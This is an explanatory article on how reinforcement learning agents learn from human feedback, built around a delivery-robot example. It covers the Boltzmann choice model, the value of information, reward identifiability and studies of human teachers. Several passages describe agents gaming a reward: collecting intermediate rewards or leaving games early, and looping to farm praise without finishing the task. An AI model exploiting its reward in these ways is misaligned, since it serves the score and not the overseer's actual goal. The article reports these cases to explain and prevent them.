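# Feedback relevance in reinforcement learning: what an agent can learn when the overseer's guidance does not match the task

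## What reinforcement learning takes from a human teacher

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, learns how to behave by trial and error from numerical rewards. When nobody can specify those rewards in advance, a person can guide the agent instead, for example by showing it what to do, comparing its attempts or stopping it. This person is the overseer, also called a teacher, advisor, mentor or expert, depending on the field. An overseer's guidance can be sound but concern something other than the skill the agent has to learn. For example, an overseer who forbids damage may never show the agent how to do the job. Feedback relevance is how much a piece of feedback can improve the agent's choice among the behaviours available to it in its task. Feedback is off-target when it concerns something else, even if it is correct.

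### States, actions and rewards

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores that step. The agent picks actions by following a policy, a rule that gives each state either one action or a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

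Suppose a robot must carry a cup to a table. It can take a 4-step route and break a vase on the way, take a safe 8-step route, or stay put. The reward is 10 for delivery, −20 for breaking the vase and −1 for each step, with no discount. The short route earns a total of 10 − 20 − 4 = −14, the long route 10 − 8 = 2, and staying put 0. The long route is best, but only 2 points better than staying put.

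### Why the reward comes from people

The robot would need no overseer if it had these numbers in its memory, but in practice designers struggle to supply them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal often produces behaviour that scores well but does not satisfy people. If the designer of the delivery robot writes down 10 for the cup and −1 per step but forgets the vase, the robot takes the short route, which earns 6 points by the written reward and −14 by the true one. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases from games in which agents gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or left the game early to escape negative rewards.

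It is also impractical for a person to score each of the agent's actions. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as Christiano and colleagues point out, and people find it hard to score consistently. The usual solution is to treat the true reward as unknown and infer it from much less human feedback.

For the delivery robot, three hypotheses about the overseer's wishes are enough. Under all of them a step costs 1.

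| Hypothesis | Short route | Long route | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: delivery and vase both matter | −14 | 2 | 0 |
| H2: delivery is worth nothing | −24 | −8 | 0 |
| H3: the vase is worth nothing | 6 | 2 | 0 |

H1 is true, but the robot is not given this information. H3 corresponds to the designer who forgot the vase. A robot that acts on H2 does nothing, because under H2 every step is penalized and no delivery is rewarded.

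### Forms of feedback

| Form | Example in the delivery task | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The overseer steers the robot along the long route | This behaviour is at least as good as any other the overseer could have shown |
| Comparison | The overseer watches two attempts and picks one | Which of the two is better |
| Rating | The overseer gives an attempt 4 out of 5 | A rough place on a scale, without the size of the gaps |
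| Correction | The overseer pushes the robot aside or says "more to the left" | The direction in which the behaviour improves |
| Stop signal | The overseer presses the off button near the vase | Carrying on would have been worse than halting |
| Advice in words | "Take the long route", or "do not break the vase" | Either what to do or only what to avoid |

Advice is the broadest kind of human teaching signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines it as any teaching signal that the teacher can give without performing the task. The paper separates general instructions, which name the action to take in a given situation, from general constraints, which only limit the agent's conduct. A prohibition is a constraint because it rules out a behaviour without specifying an alternative. A stop signal is a prohibition given while the robot is moving.

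Each form of feedback leaves different parts of the reward undetermined. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, fitted reward functions to several kinds of feedback in simulated grid worlds. Demonstrations fixed the reward along the expert's path but left large regions undetermined. Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings. Stops clearly marked the unsafe regions but offered little guidance beyond avoiding them. The feedback was synthetic, so these patterns describe ideal or artificially noisy overseers, not people. Similarly, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude from the literature that emergency stops are a supplement, too sparse to teach a reward function alone.

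Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared kinds of feedback by the volume of reward functions that remained consistent with each. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest volume and emergency stops the largest. Stops came last even with unlimited feedback, because a stop only compares a trajectory with the same trajectory halted early and carries no information about features that the trajectory never meets. But a less informative kind of feedback can still teach more when it concerns what matters most in the task. In a grid world with lava, an agent taught by stops did better in unseen layouts than one taught by randomly drawn comparisons. The stops clustered just before the lava, which dominated the true reward, whereas two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched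 it.

Corrections fall somewhere between scores and demonstrations. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) guided a learning agent's exploration with directional hints such as "more to the left". For the same gain in speed, the agent needed five times fewer labels than with good-or-bad scores in a billiards task, and almost ten times fewer in a navigation task for a four-legged robot. For navigation, 350 to 500 hints were enough, but so were 50 to 100 demonstrations. A program generated most of these labels in place of a person. In a real-world trial with human feedback, collecting 500 hints took about 40 minutes.

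### From a choice to a reward

To learn from any of this feedback, the robot needs a model of how the overseer's wishes produce it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one model covers most of the forms above. The model treats feedback as a choice from a set of options, called the choice set. A grounding maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, since only behaviour has a reward. In a comparison, the options are the two attempts on display, while in a demonstration they are all the trajectories the overseer could have shown, which are not listed explicitly.

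The probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over the whole choice set

This is the Boltzmann model. Its parameter β, which is zero or greater, measures how consistently the overseer picks the better option. Suppose the overseer demonstrates one of the robot's three behaviours and H1 holds. At β = 0, each behaviour has a probability of one third, and the demonstration carries no information. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are 49% for the long route, 41% for staying put and 10% for the short route. At β = 1, they are 88%, 12% and almost zero. As β grows without limit, the overseer always picks the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that its reward must be at least as high as that of every alternative.

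With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

which is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, the usual basis for learning from comparisons. Only the difference in reward counts. Let the overseer compare the long route with staying put, at β = 1. Under H1 and H3 the difference is 2 and the overseer prefers the long route with probability 0.88; under H2 the difference is −8 and the probability falls to 0.0003. An answer of "long" therefore all but eliminates H2, by Bayes' rule, and leaves H1 and H3 level. If the overseer compares the long route with the short one, the difference is 16 under H1 and also 16 under H2, because both routes end in a delivery and its value cancels. This comparison can expose H3, but it carries no information about whether delivery matters.

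Jeon and colleagues interpret a stop signal as a choice between two paths. Saying "off" chooses the path up to that moment followed by standing still, and staying silent chooses the path the robot was about to complete. If the overseer halts the robot after two steps of the short route, before the vase, then under H1 the overseer has chosen a path with a total reward of −2 over one with −14. Baur and colleagues instead model the chance of a stop as rising with the reward the robot has already lost through poor actions.

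The Boltzmann model has a theoretical justification, but it leaves out a good deal about how people behave. Jeon and colleagues derive it from an overseer who settles for options that are on average close enough to the best, where a lower standard means a lower β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that most methods treat β as one fixed number for the overall noise in human feedback, so it does not capture systematic bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the model describes an inability to optimise, but not a person who is still finding out what they want. The formula also makes gross errors almost impossible. At β = 1 and a difference of 16, the overseer would pick the worse route about once in nine million comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious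 the question.

### The loop of feedback, reward model and policy

Christiano and colleagues also built the training loop that most later work follows. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system selects pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to the overseer, who marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
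3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these answers through the comparison formula, and its output becomes the predicted reward.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and overseers took an average of three to five seconds to answer. They judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula. Collecting new comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

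Developers of language models apply the same idea to text. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual order, which is supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model on pairwise preferences, then reinforcement learning. Some developers use a fixed collection of preferences and others gather new ones as they go, a distinction that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. In this literature, β often stands for something other than the overseer's consistency. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for example, it is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference model.

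In all these versions, the policy depends on the overseer only through the reward model. The reward model's starting assumptions determine whatever the feedback does not, and the policy then optimises the resulting reward. The choice of queries, the questions put to the overseer, therefore matters as much as the number of answers.

### "Do not break the vase"

Suppose the overseer tells the delivery robot only "do not break the vase". This feedback is correct and concerns the largest number in the reward table. It rules out the short route, but the robot can comply by either taking the long route or staying put.

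Jeon and colleagues discuss a similar instruction, "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it literally, but they argue that this reading is wrong because a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so. In their model, this argument depends on the choice set, and the delivery robot shows how much. Assume that the three hypotheses start with equal weight, that β = 1, and that each utterance stands for an even mix of the behaviours it allows. Before the overseer speaks, the long route has an expected return of −1.3 and the short route −10.7, so the robot stays put.

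If the robot assumes that the overseer was choosing between saying the sentence and saying nothing, H3 drops to about 7%, while H1 and H2 are at 46% each. The long route now has an expected return of −2.6. The robot has learned that the vase matters, but it still stays put.

If the robot assumes that the overseer could also have said "stay where you are", then after hearing the same sentence it gives H1 a probability of 81% and H2 a probability of 2%. The expected return of the long route rises to 1.8, and the robot delivers the cup. But the overseer never mentioned delivery and may have been thinking only of the vase, so it is unclear what the robot has learned about delivering.

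## What makes a piece of feedback relevant to a task

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of relevance, so whether "do not break the vase" is relevant to delivering the cup depends on the definition used. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collects the terms that earlier papers used for good feedback and groups them under seven criteria, including precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. Relevance is not a separate criterion and appears only as part of informativeness, in the phrase "novel and relevant information".

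Researchers who study language define relevance in several ways. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) draws on relevance theory, an account of communication in which relevance depends on effect and effort. It also considers a purely numerical measure, the divergence between the listener's probabilities before and after an utterance. Merin's theory, summarised on the reference page *Merin–Van Rooy Bridge*, measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one side of a yes-or-no issue. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) instead adopts a definition in which an utterance is relevant if it improves the listener's later decisions. *Relevance of Communicative acts* adds that the right measure depends on the conversational setting, since the two sides in a debate want opposite things. An overseer and an agent, by contrast, are normally on the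 same side.

The action-based definition suits reinforcement learning because an agent's beliefs affect its return only through its actions. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. A remark about a passing cloud can be as informative as a remark about an incoming car, but only the car affects whether the friend should cross.

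### Value of information

Decision theorists have had a measure for this since the 1960s, the value of information. Applied to feedback, it gives the following definition:

relevance = average, over the feedback the agent might hear, of the best expected return after hearing it − best expected return before hearing it

The "best" policy is the one with the highest expected return among those available to the agent, given its current beliefs. For example, suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to H1 (delivery and vase both matter), H2 (delivery is worth nothing) and H3 (the vase is worth nothing). Before any feedback, its best choice is to stay put, for a return of 0, because both routes have a negative expected return.

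Now let the robot ask the overseer to choose between two behaviours, and assume that the overseer always picks the better one.

| Question | Answer | Probability | Hypotheses left | Best choice | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route or stay? | Short | 1/3 | H3 | Short route | 6 |
| Short route or stay? | Stay | 2/3 | H1, H2 | Stay put | 0 |
| Long route or stay? | Long | 2/3 | H1, H3 | Long route | 2 |
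| Long route or stay? | Stay | 1/3 | H2 | Stay put | 0 |

"Short route or stay?" is worth 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 0 − 0 = 2 points. "Long route or stay?" is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 − 0 = 4/3 points. The robot should therefore prefer to ask about the short route, because it has a one-in-three chance of learning that it can collect 6 points. But H1 is true, so the overseer will answer "stay", and the robot's best choice is still to stay put. If it had asked about the long route, the overseer would have said "long" and the robot would have earned 2 points. The value of information depends on what the robot knows when it asks, so the question with the higher value can still lead to a worse result.

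No feedback about the reward can be worth more than complete knowledge of it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines this upper limit as the average return of an agent that knows the true reward, minus the return of an agent that must pick one policy for the average reward. If the delivery robot knew which hypothesis held, it would earn 2 under H1, 0 under H2 and 6 under H3, so the limit is 8/3. A demonstration by a perfectly consistent overseer reaches this limit, because each hypothesis has a different best behaviour.

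The value of information is also never negative when judged by the agent's own beliefs. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves this by pointing out that an agent can always ignore what it has observed and act as it would have anyway. But if the agent is wrong about how the overseer produces feedback, using the feedback can lower the true return.

A single message needs slightly different treatment from a question whose answer is still open. Suppose a confident robot gives H3 a probability of 90% and H1 and H2 5% each. It plans to take the short route, with an expected return of 3.5. It asks "short route or stay?", hears "stay", and drops H3. Its best choice is now to stay put, for a return of 0. One way to value the answer is to subtract the best expected return before it from the best expected return after it, which gives −3.5. Another is to compare the new plan with the old one under the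 robot's new beliefs. With only H1 and H2 left, the short route has an expected return of −19, so staying put is a gain of 19. *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (2003), a linguistics paper by van Rooy, defines both measures. They are equal when averaged over all the answers to a question, but only the first can be negative for a single answer. It is negative here because the robot's earlier estimate was too high, not because the answer made the robot worse off. The second is therefore the more sensible measure of relevance for one piece of feedback.

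Both measures depend on the agent as well as the feedback. The answer "stay" is worth 19 points to the confident robot but nothing to the robot with equal probabilities, which would have stayed anyway.

### Accuracy, reliability and quantity

Feedback is accurate if it is true. In Sumers, Ho and colleagues, *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, truthfulness concerns the listener's beliefs and relevance concerns the listener's actions, so a statement can be true but irrelevant, or relevant but false. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example of true but irrelevant feedback. When observing a reward carries a penalty, an agent should not observe the rewards of states it cannot avoid. If every route in the building crosses the same doorway, the exact reward for crossing it does not affect the choice of route.

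A false message can improve a decision. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues simulated speakers who could send a listener one message about how much a colour or shape was worth before the listener picked one of three objects. When the speaker cared only about the listener's beliefs, it always told the truth, and the listener earned 0.54 on average. When the speaker cared about the listener's reward, it told the truth only 36% of the time and mostly exaggerated, and the listener earned 1.28. But across all the choices the listener could have faced, the exaggerations yielded 0.52, slightly less than the truthful messages. So a false message can help with one decision but lead to worse ones if the agent applies it elsewhere.

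Reliability is how often the overseer answers correctly, and it affects a question's value by changing how much the robot updates its beliefs after an answer. Suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and the robot knows this. The value of asking "long route or stay?" falls from 1.33 to 0.93 points, but the value of asking "short route or stay?" falls from 2 to 0.53, because a mistaken "short" sends the robot through the vase. The long-route question is now worth more than the short-route one. If the overseer is wrong one time in three, "long route or stay?" is worth nothing, because the answer shifts the robot's probabilities slightly but never enough to make it move.

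The amount of information in an answer does not determine how much it helps with the task. Each of the two questions separates one hypothesis from the other two, so with a perfect overseer each reduces the robot's uncertainty by 0.92 bits, but one is worth 2 points and the other 1.33. Many systems choose their questions by expected information gain, which ignores this difference. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that this measure can give a high score to a question that yields nothing relevant to the task.

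Their alternative is a language-model assistant that imagines possible answers, estimates how much each would improve its next action, and subtracts a penalty for asking. In household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked by around 6%. A language model simulated the users, so the results do not measure how people would respond, but they do support the narrower point that more answers need not lead to better decisions. When users could correct the assistant afterwards, asking first often had no advantage over acting and waiting for the correction, but a correction would come too late if a robot had already broken a vase.

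### Ways to miss the task

Suppose an overseer tells a chess program to hurt no one. If the program can only choose legal moves, the instruction doesn't match the task because every available policy already complies. The instruction doesn't change the program's best move, so its value is zero, even though its subject is serious. If engineers connect the program to a mechanical arm that moves the pieces next to a child's hand, the same instruction can become valuable, because some of the new policies are dangerous.

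The delivery robot shows another kind of mismatch. If a person replaces the vase and the numbers stay the same, "Hurt no one", taken literally, rules out H3. This is worth 19 points to the confident robot that was about to take the short route, and nothing to the robot with equal probabilities. Both robots end up standing still, because the overseer has told them about the harm and they still don't know enough about the delivery. The feedback is relevant to avoiding a bad policy but not to learning how to deliver.

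Feedback can also belong to a different time. Suppose that yesterday the overseer correctly advised the robot to use the left-hand corridor, and today's delivery is in a building with no such corridor. As an instruction, the advice is now worthless. A description of the reason might not be. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied this difference with a learner who gathers mushrooms. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, while a description gives the value of a feature such as "green". They scored an utterance by combining its use now with its use later:

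usefulness = (1/H) × present usefulness + (1 − 1/H) × future usefulness

The horizon, H, is the number of choices the learner makes before getting more help. With H = 1, only the mushrooms in view matter, and instructions did best. As H grew, descriptions overtook them. At long horizons, the simulated teacher preferred to describe green mushrooms even when this was irrelevant to the current patch, because that fact was the most useful for later patches. So yesterday's advice may be irrelevant to today's task but relevant to the longer job that includes both days' tasks. If the overseer had explained that wet floors are slippery, the robot could still use the explanation today.

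Advice can also be relevant to today's task but wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's overseer says "take the short route" by mistake. The advice bears directly on the robot's choice, so a robot that trusts it earns −14 instead of 0. If the overseer is usually right, the robot still had good reason, before hearing the message, to listen. A mistake about the colour of the vase would not have reduced the robot's reward, because it would not have affected the choice of route.

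Praise given after a task is over is of no use for that task, because the robot has no choices left to make in it. The praise is useful if the robot will make another delivery. How useful it is depends on what the robot thinks the praise is about, and to work that out, the robot needs a model of how the overseer chose to give it.

### Choice sets and groundings

The value of information presupposes that the agent can turn feedback into a change of belief. The formalism of Jeon and colleagues does this with the choice set, the grounding and the Boltzmann likelihood. If the robot receives several pieces of feedback, it multiplies their likelihoods, on the assumption that they are independent once the reward is given. Comparisons and demonstrations are straightforward because their options are themselves behaviours. Other kinds need more interpretation:

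| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Physical push | All the pushes that the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Praise or reprimand | Praise, reprimand | Praise stands for what the robot did, a reprimand for what the overseer expected it to do |
| A reward function written by a designer | All the reward functions that the designer could have written | The behaviour that each would produce in the training environment |
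| The condition of a room | All the conditions in which the robot could have found it | Past human behaviour that would have led to that condition |

The entry for praise determines what the delivery robot can learn from "well done". Suppose the robot took the long route when the overseer had expected it to stay put. Praise then means the long route was better than staying, which rules out H2. If the overseer had expected the short route, the same words mean the long route was better than the short one, which rules out H3 but doesn't show whether delivery is worth anything. The robot therefore draws a wrong conclusion if it makes a wrong assumption about the choice set or the overseer's expectation.

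The off button gives the overseer two options, stopping the robot or letting it carry on, which is the smallest choice set that can carry information. After two steps of the short route, stopping is worth −2 under every hypothesis, while carrying on is worth −14 under H1, −24 under H2 and 6 under H3. A perfectly consistent overseer presses the button under H1 and H2 but not under H3, so a press lets the robot discard H3. The robot learns only that stopping is better than carrying on. The stop gives no direct evidence about whether the long route is better than standing still, because the long route was not one of the options.

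If the overseer is less consistent, a stop slightly misleads the robot about delivery. At β = 0.1, the overseer presses the stop button with probability 77% under H1, 90% under H2 and 31% under H3. A robot that starts with equal probabilities for the three hypotheses updates them to 39%, 45% and 16% after a stop. It now considers H2, under which delivery is worth nothing, the most probable, although the overseer wants the cup delivered. This happens because continuing is worst under H2, which makes a stop most likely under that hypothesis.

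Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn more by also considering the kinds of feedback that the overseer did not use. For example, someone who switches the robot off has decided against correcting it. Under H1, an overseer who could as easily have steered the robot on to the long route at the start would have preferred to do so, because that scores 2 points and stopping scores 0. A stop at the start would therefore favour H2 even more strongly. This inference is sound only if the overseer had the alternative in mind.

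### What the data cannot distinguish

In the off-button example, more stops of the same kind from a consistent overseer would not help the robot tell H1 from H2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this limit in general, treating a source of data as a function from the true reward to feedback. If two reward functions produce the same feedback, an agent cannot tell them apart however much of that feedback it receives, so the reward is only partially identifiable.

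Data that fit several reward functions can still be sufficient for the agent's purpose, such as finding the optimal policy in a given environment. They are sufficient if any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same result. For example, the answer "stay" to "short route or stay?" leaves H1 and H2 tied. The tie is harmless if the robot can only take the short route or stay put, because staying is optimal under both hypotheses. It matters if the robot can also take the long route, because the two hypotheses then have different optimal actions.

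Demonstrations can also leave the reward ambiguous and still be enough for a task. Skalse and colleagues analysed an expert who follows the Boltzmann model, which means the expert takes every action some of the time but better actions more often. Even with unlimited demonstrations from this expert, an agent cannot detect two kinds of change to the reward. One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for the discount, when the agent leaves. The other shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither change affects which policy is optimal in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, so the demonstrations are enough to find the best policy there.

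Reward functions learned from demonstrations can fail once the environment changes. Suppose a passage leads past a plant, which the robot knocks over half of the time. The true reward is 0 if the plant stays up and −6 if it falls, so the average reward for using the passage is −3. A reward function with these two values swapped has the same average, so an agent cannot tell the two functions apart from demonstrations in this building. If someone then moves the plant so that the robot always knocks it over, the true reward for the passage is −6, but the swapped function gives 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen wherever the consequences of an action differ between the two environments, and that the learned average reward for such an action can take any value. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the action's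 outcome.

Comparisons can fail even when the environment stays the same, if outcomes are uncertain, because an overseer who never errs reveals only the order of the outcomes. Suppose the short route breaks the vase half of the time, and the overseer ranks a short trip with the vase intact first, then the long route, then staying put, then a short trip with a broken vase. This order is the same whether the last of these totals −14 or −1. In the first case the short route is worth (6 − 14) ÷ 2 = −4 on average, so the robot should take the long route for 2 points. In the second it is worth (6 − 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5, so the robot should take the short route. The robot could tell the two cases apart if the overseer sometimes erred, because the frequency of errors would show how far apart two options are in value, but this requires unlimited data and errors that follow the Boltzmann model exactly.

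Two sources of feedback can together settle what neither settles alone, if they leave different ambiguities. The answer to "Short route or stay?" fits both H1 and H2, and the answer to "long route or stay?" fits both H1 and H3, so only H1 fits both answers. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if neither already resolves everything the other does. But most of the sources they analysed leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggest gathering data from several environments instead.

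All these results describe what a learner could infer from unlimited feedback if it models the overseer correctly. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and a learner with the wrong model can settle on a reward function that perfect data from the same overseer would have ruled out.

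## What human teachers mean by praise, correction and "no"

The simplest model of an overseer treats every signal as a reward. Praise adds points, a reprimand subtracts them, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most. Many early systems for teaching robots and game characters worked this way. Between 2006 and 2020, several groups of researchers tested this model against the behaviour of untrained teachers and found several ways in which a person's signals differ from rewards. The exact percentages may not apply to current systems, because the learners in these experiments were much simpler and people adapt to the learner they are teaching.

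### Guidance through the reward channel

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and pick up, put down and use flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state. Participants could only send the robot a score between −1 and 1, either about the whole scene or, by clicking on an object, about that object. The instructions described the scores as feedback, and the algorithm treated both kinds of score as ordinary reward.

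Many participants used the object scores to suggest what the robot should do next. The clearest sign was that 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. No correct sequence of actions could have earned this praise, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted it as a suggestion to pick the object up. Q-learning cannot represent a suggestion and credits the praise to whatever has just happened. Similarly, if the delivery robot treats praise as reward and the overseer says "good" when it pauses at the entrance to the long route, meaning "yes, go in there", the robot learns to pause there.

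On average, 69.8% of the scores were positive. Most participants gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly, so its improvement does not fully explain the positive scores. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people were trying to motivate the robot, and some participants said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, participants may have given up on negative scores because the robot showed no immediate reaction to them. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

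Participants also changed how they taught. The researchers had expected feedback to become rarer as people got used to the task, but the number of scores per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Many stopped giving object scores after noticing these had no special effect. Seventeen of the 18 participants taught the robot to bake the cake, so a learner can misread part of what its teacher means and still succeed.

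### Praise for progress can create a loop

A learner that maximises praise may find a way to collect it without doing the job. Suppose the overseer gives the delivery robot +1 for each step towards the table along the long route, which takes 8 steps, and −0.5 for each step back, and the robot treats these scores as its only reward. A direct delivery earns 8 points. But one step back and one step forward add −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 points, and the robot can repeat this detour. If it makes 20 of these detours before delivering the cup, it earns 18 points. If nothing limits the length of the trip, it can keep raising its score by never arriving.

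Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The overseer can remove it by deducting at least 1 point for each backward step, so that a detour earns no extra points, or by rewarding only the delivery.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used these cycles to work out what people mean by praise. A teacher who uses praise as an incentive should avoid creating them, or close them once the learner exploits them, but a teacher who uses praise to tell the learner which actions are correct has no reason to worry about them.

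In the first experiment, 39 participants scored 24 moves by virtual dogs, which had to reach a house along a path without entering a garden. The scale ran from −1 for a mild electric shock, through scolding, no response and praise, to 1 for treats. The average scores for a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden added up to +1.20, so a dog that only wanted treats would gain by repeating the loop. Thirty-six participants created at least one profitable loop. For loops that included punishments, the researchers checked that they were profitable against each participant's view of which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would welcome.

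The participants gave different kinds of feedback. One group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 rewarded the dog for stepping on any permitted tile, even if it was walking away from the house. Most of this second group knew the goal, because they had mentioned the house when the researchers asked what the dog was supposed to learn, but their feedback was mainly about where the dog was allowed to be. An agent that took this feedback as guidance towards the goal would learn to stay on the path and could still fail to reach the house.

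Ho and colleagues then tested whether teachers remove the loops over time, using a single dog that improved over several simulated days. The six-step loop was still worth 0.67 points after two days of perfect behaviour. After seven perfect days it was worth 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, but participants still rewarded the dog for intermediate steps.

In a further experiment, 180 people taught learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. Two of the six algorithms treated feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wanted, and participants could teach them the whole task. The other four treated it as reward to maximise. They generally learned to stay on the path but tended to collect praise there instead of entering the house. In simulations, however, all six algorithms learned the whole task from a teacher who rewarded only reaching the house and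 punished steps into the garden or backwards. Participants did not switch to this strategy, even when the algorithm was exploiting their praise.

People seem to think of punishment in the same way. *Punishment* (2020) reports that people expected a punishment that carried a message but imposed no loss to work as well as one that imposed a loss. When Ho and colleagues replaced the mixed scale with purely physical responses for some participants and purely verbal ones for others, they detected no difference in how the two groups taught. The agent should therefore infer what a "no" is about before estimating how large a loss it imposes.

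### Labels as evidence that an action is right

If praise is a message, the agent needs a rule for turning it into a belief. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating "right" and "wrong" as labels on an action. Let C be the teacher's consistency, the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state. Then

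P(action is right) = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This follows from Bayes' rule if the action starts with an even chance of being right and the teacher's errors are independent. A "right" label has probability C if the action is right and 1 − C if it is wrong, so each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is right by C ÷ (1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same factor. With C = 0.8, one label changes the odds by a factor of 4.

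For example, one "wrong" label gives Δ = −1. With C = 0.8, the probability that the action is right is 0.8⁻¹ ÷ (0.8⁻¹ + 0.2⁻¹) = 1.25 ÷ 6.25 = 0.2. Two "right" labels give Δ = 2 and a probability of 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" label also give 0.94, because only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters. If C = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 for any number of labels, so the agent learns nothing from them. If C is below 0.5, the teacher is wrong more often than right, and the agent should reverse the labels.

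Griffith and colleagues also derived a version for states with exactly one right action. It gives each action a weight:

weight of an action = C^(Δ of that action) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Suppose the delivery robot treats each of its three behaviours as a single action, and the overseer has labelled the short route "wrong" twice and has not labelled the others. With C = 0.8, the short route has a weight of 0.8⁻² = 1.56, while the long route and staying put each have a weight of 0.2⁻² = 25. Dividing by the total gives 3% for the short route and 48.5% for each of the others. The labels make the robot unlikely to take the short route but give it no basis for choosing between delivering by the long route and staying put. One "right" label for the long route would raise it to 79% and lower staying put to 20%.

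The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those it has learned from its own rewards. The teacher's labels therefore have the most influence where the agent's experience does not yet clearly favor one action, and that experience can outweigh a few bad labels.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. They measured the gain on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the same learner without a teacher and 1 is the maximum possible. With a correct label after every action, policy shaping gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while converting the labels into rewards gained 0.54 and 0.11. The researchers also had to choose the size of these rewards by hand, and the best value was 100 in Pac-Man but 1 in Frogger. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping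 did better than the reward conversion in Frogger but not in Pac-Man.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with C set to 0.7 and had 26 people watch recorded games and label the moves. On one board, the learner averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with a human one. On another, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher helped less than the human ones because its labels were based on only one way to win, so it marked other good moves "wrong", while people accepted several ways of winning. The simulated teacher's labels accurately described one good policy but were misleading about which moves were good.

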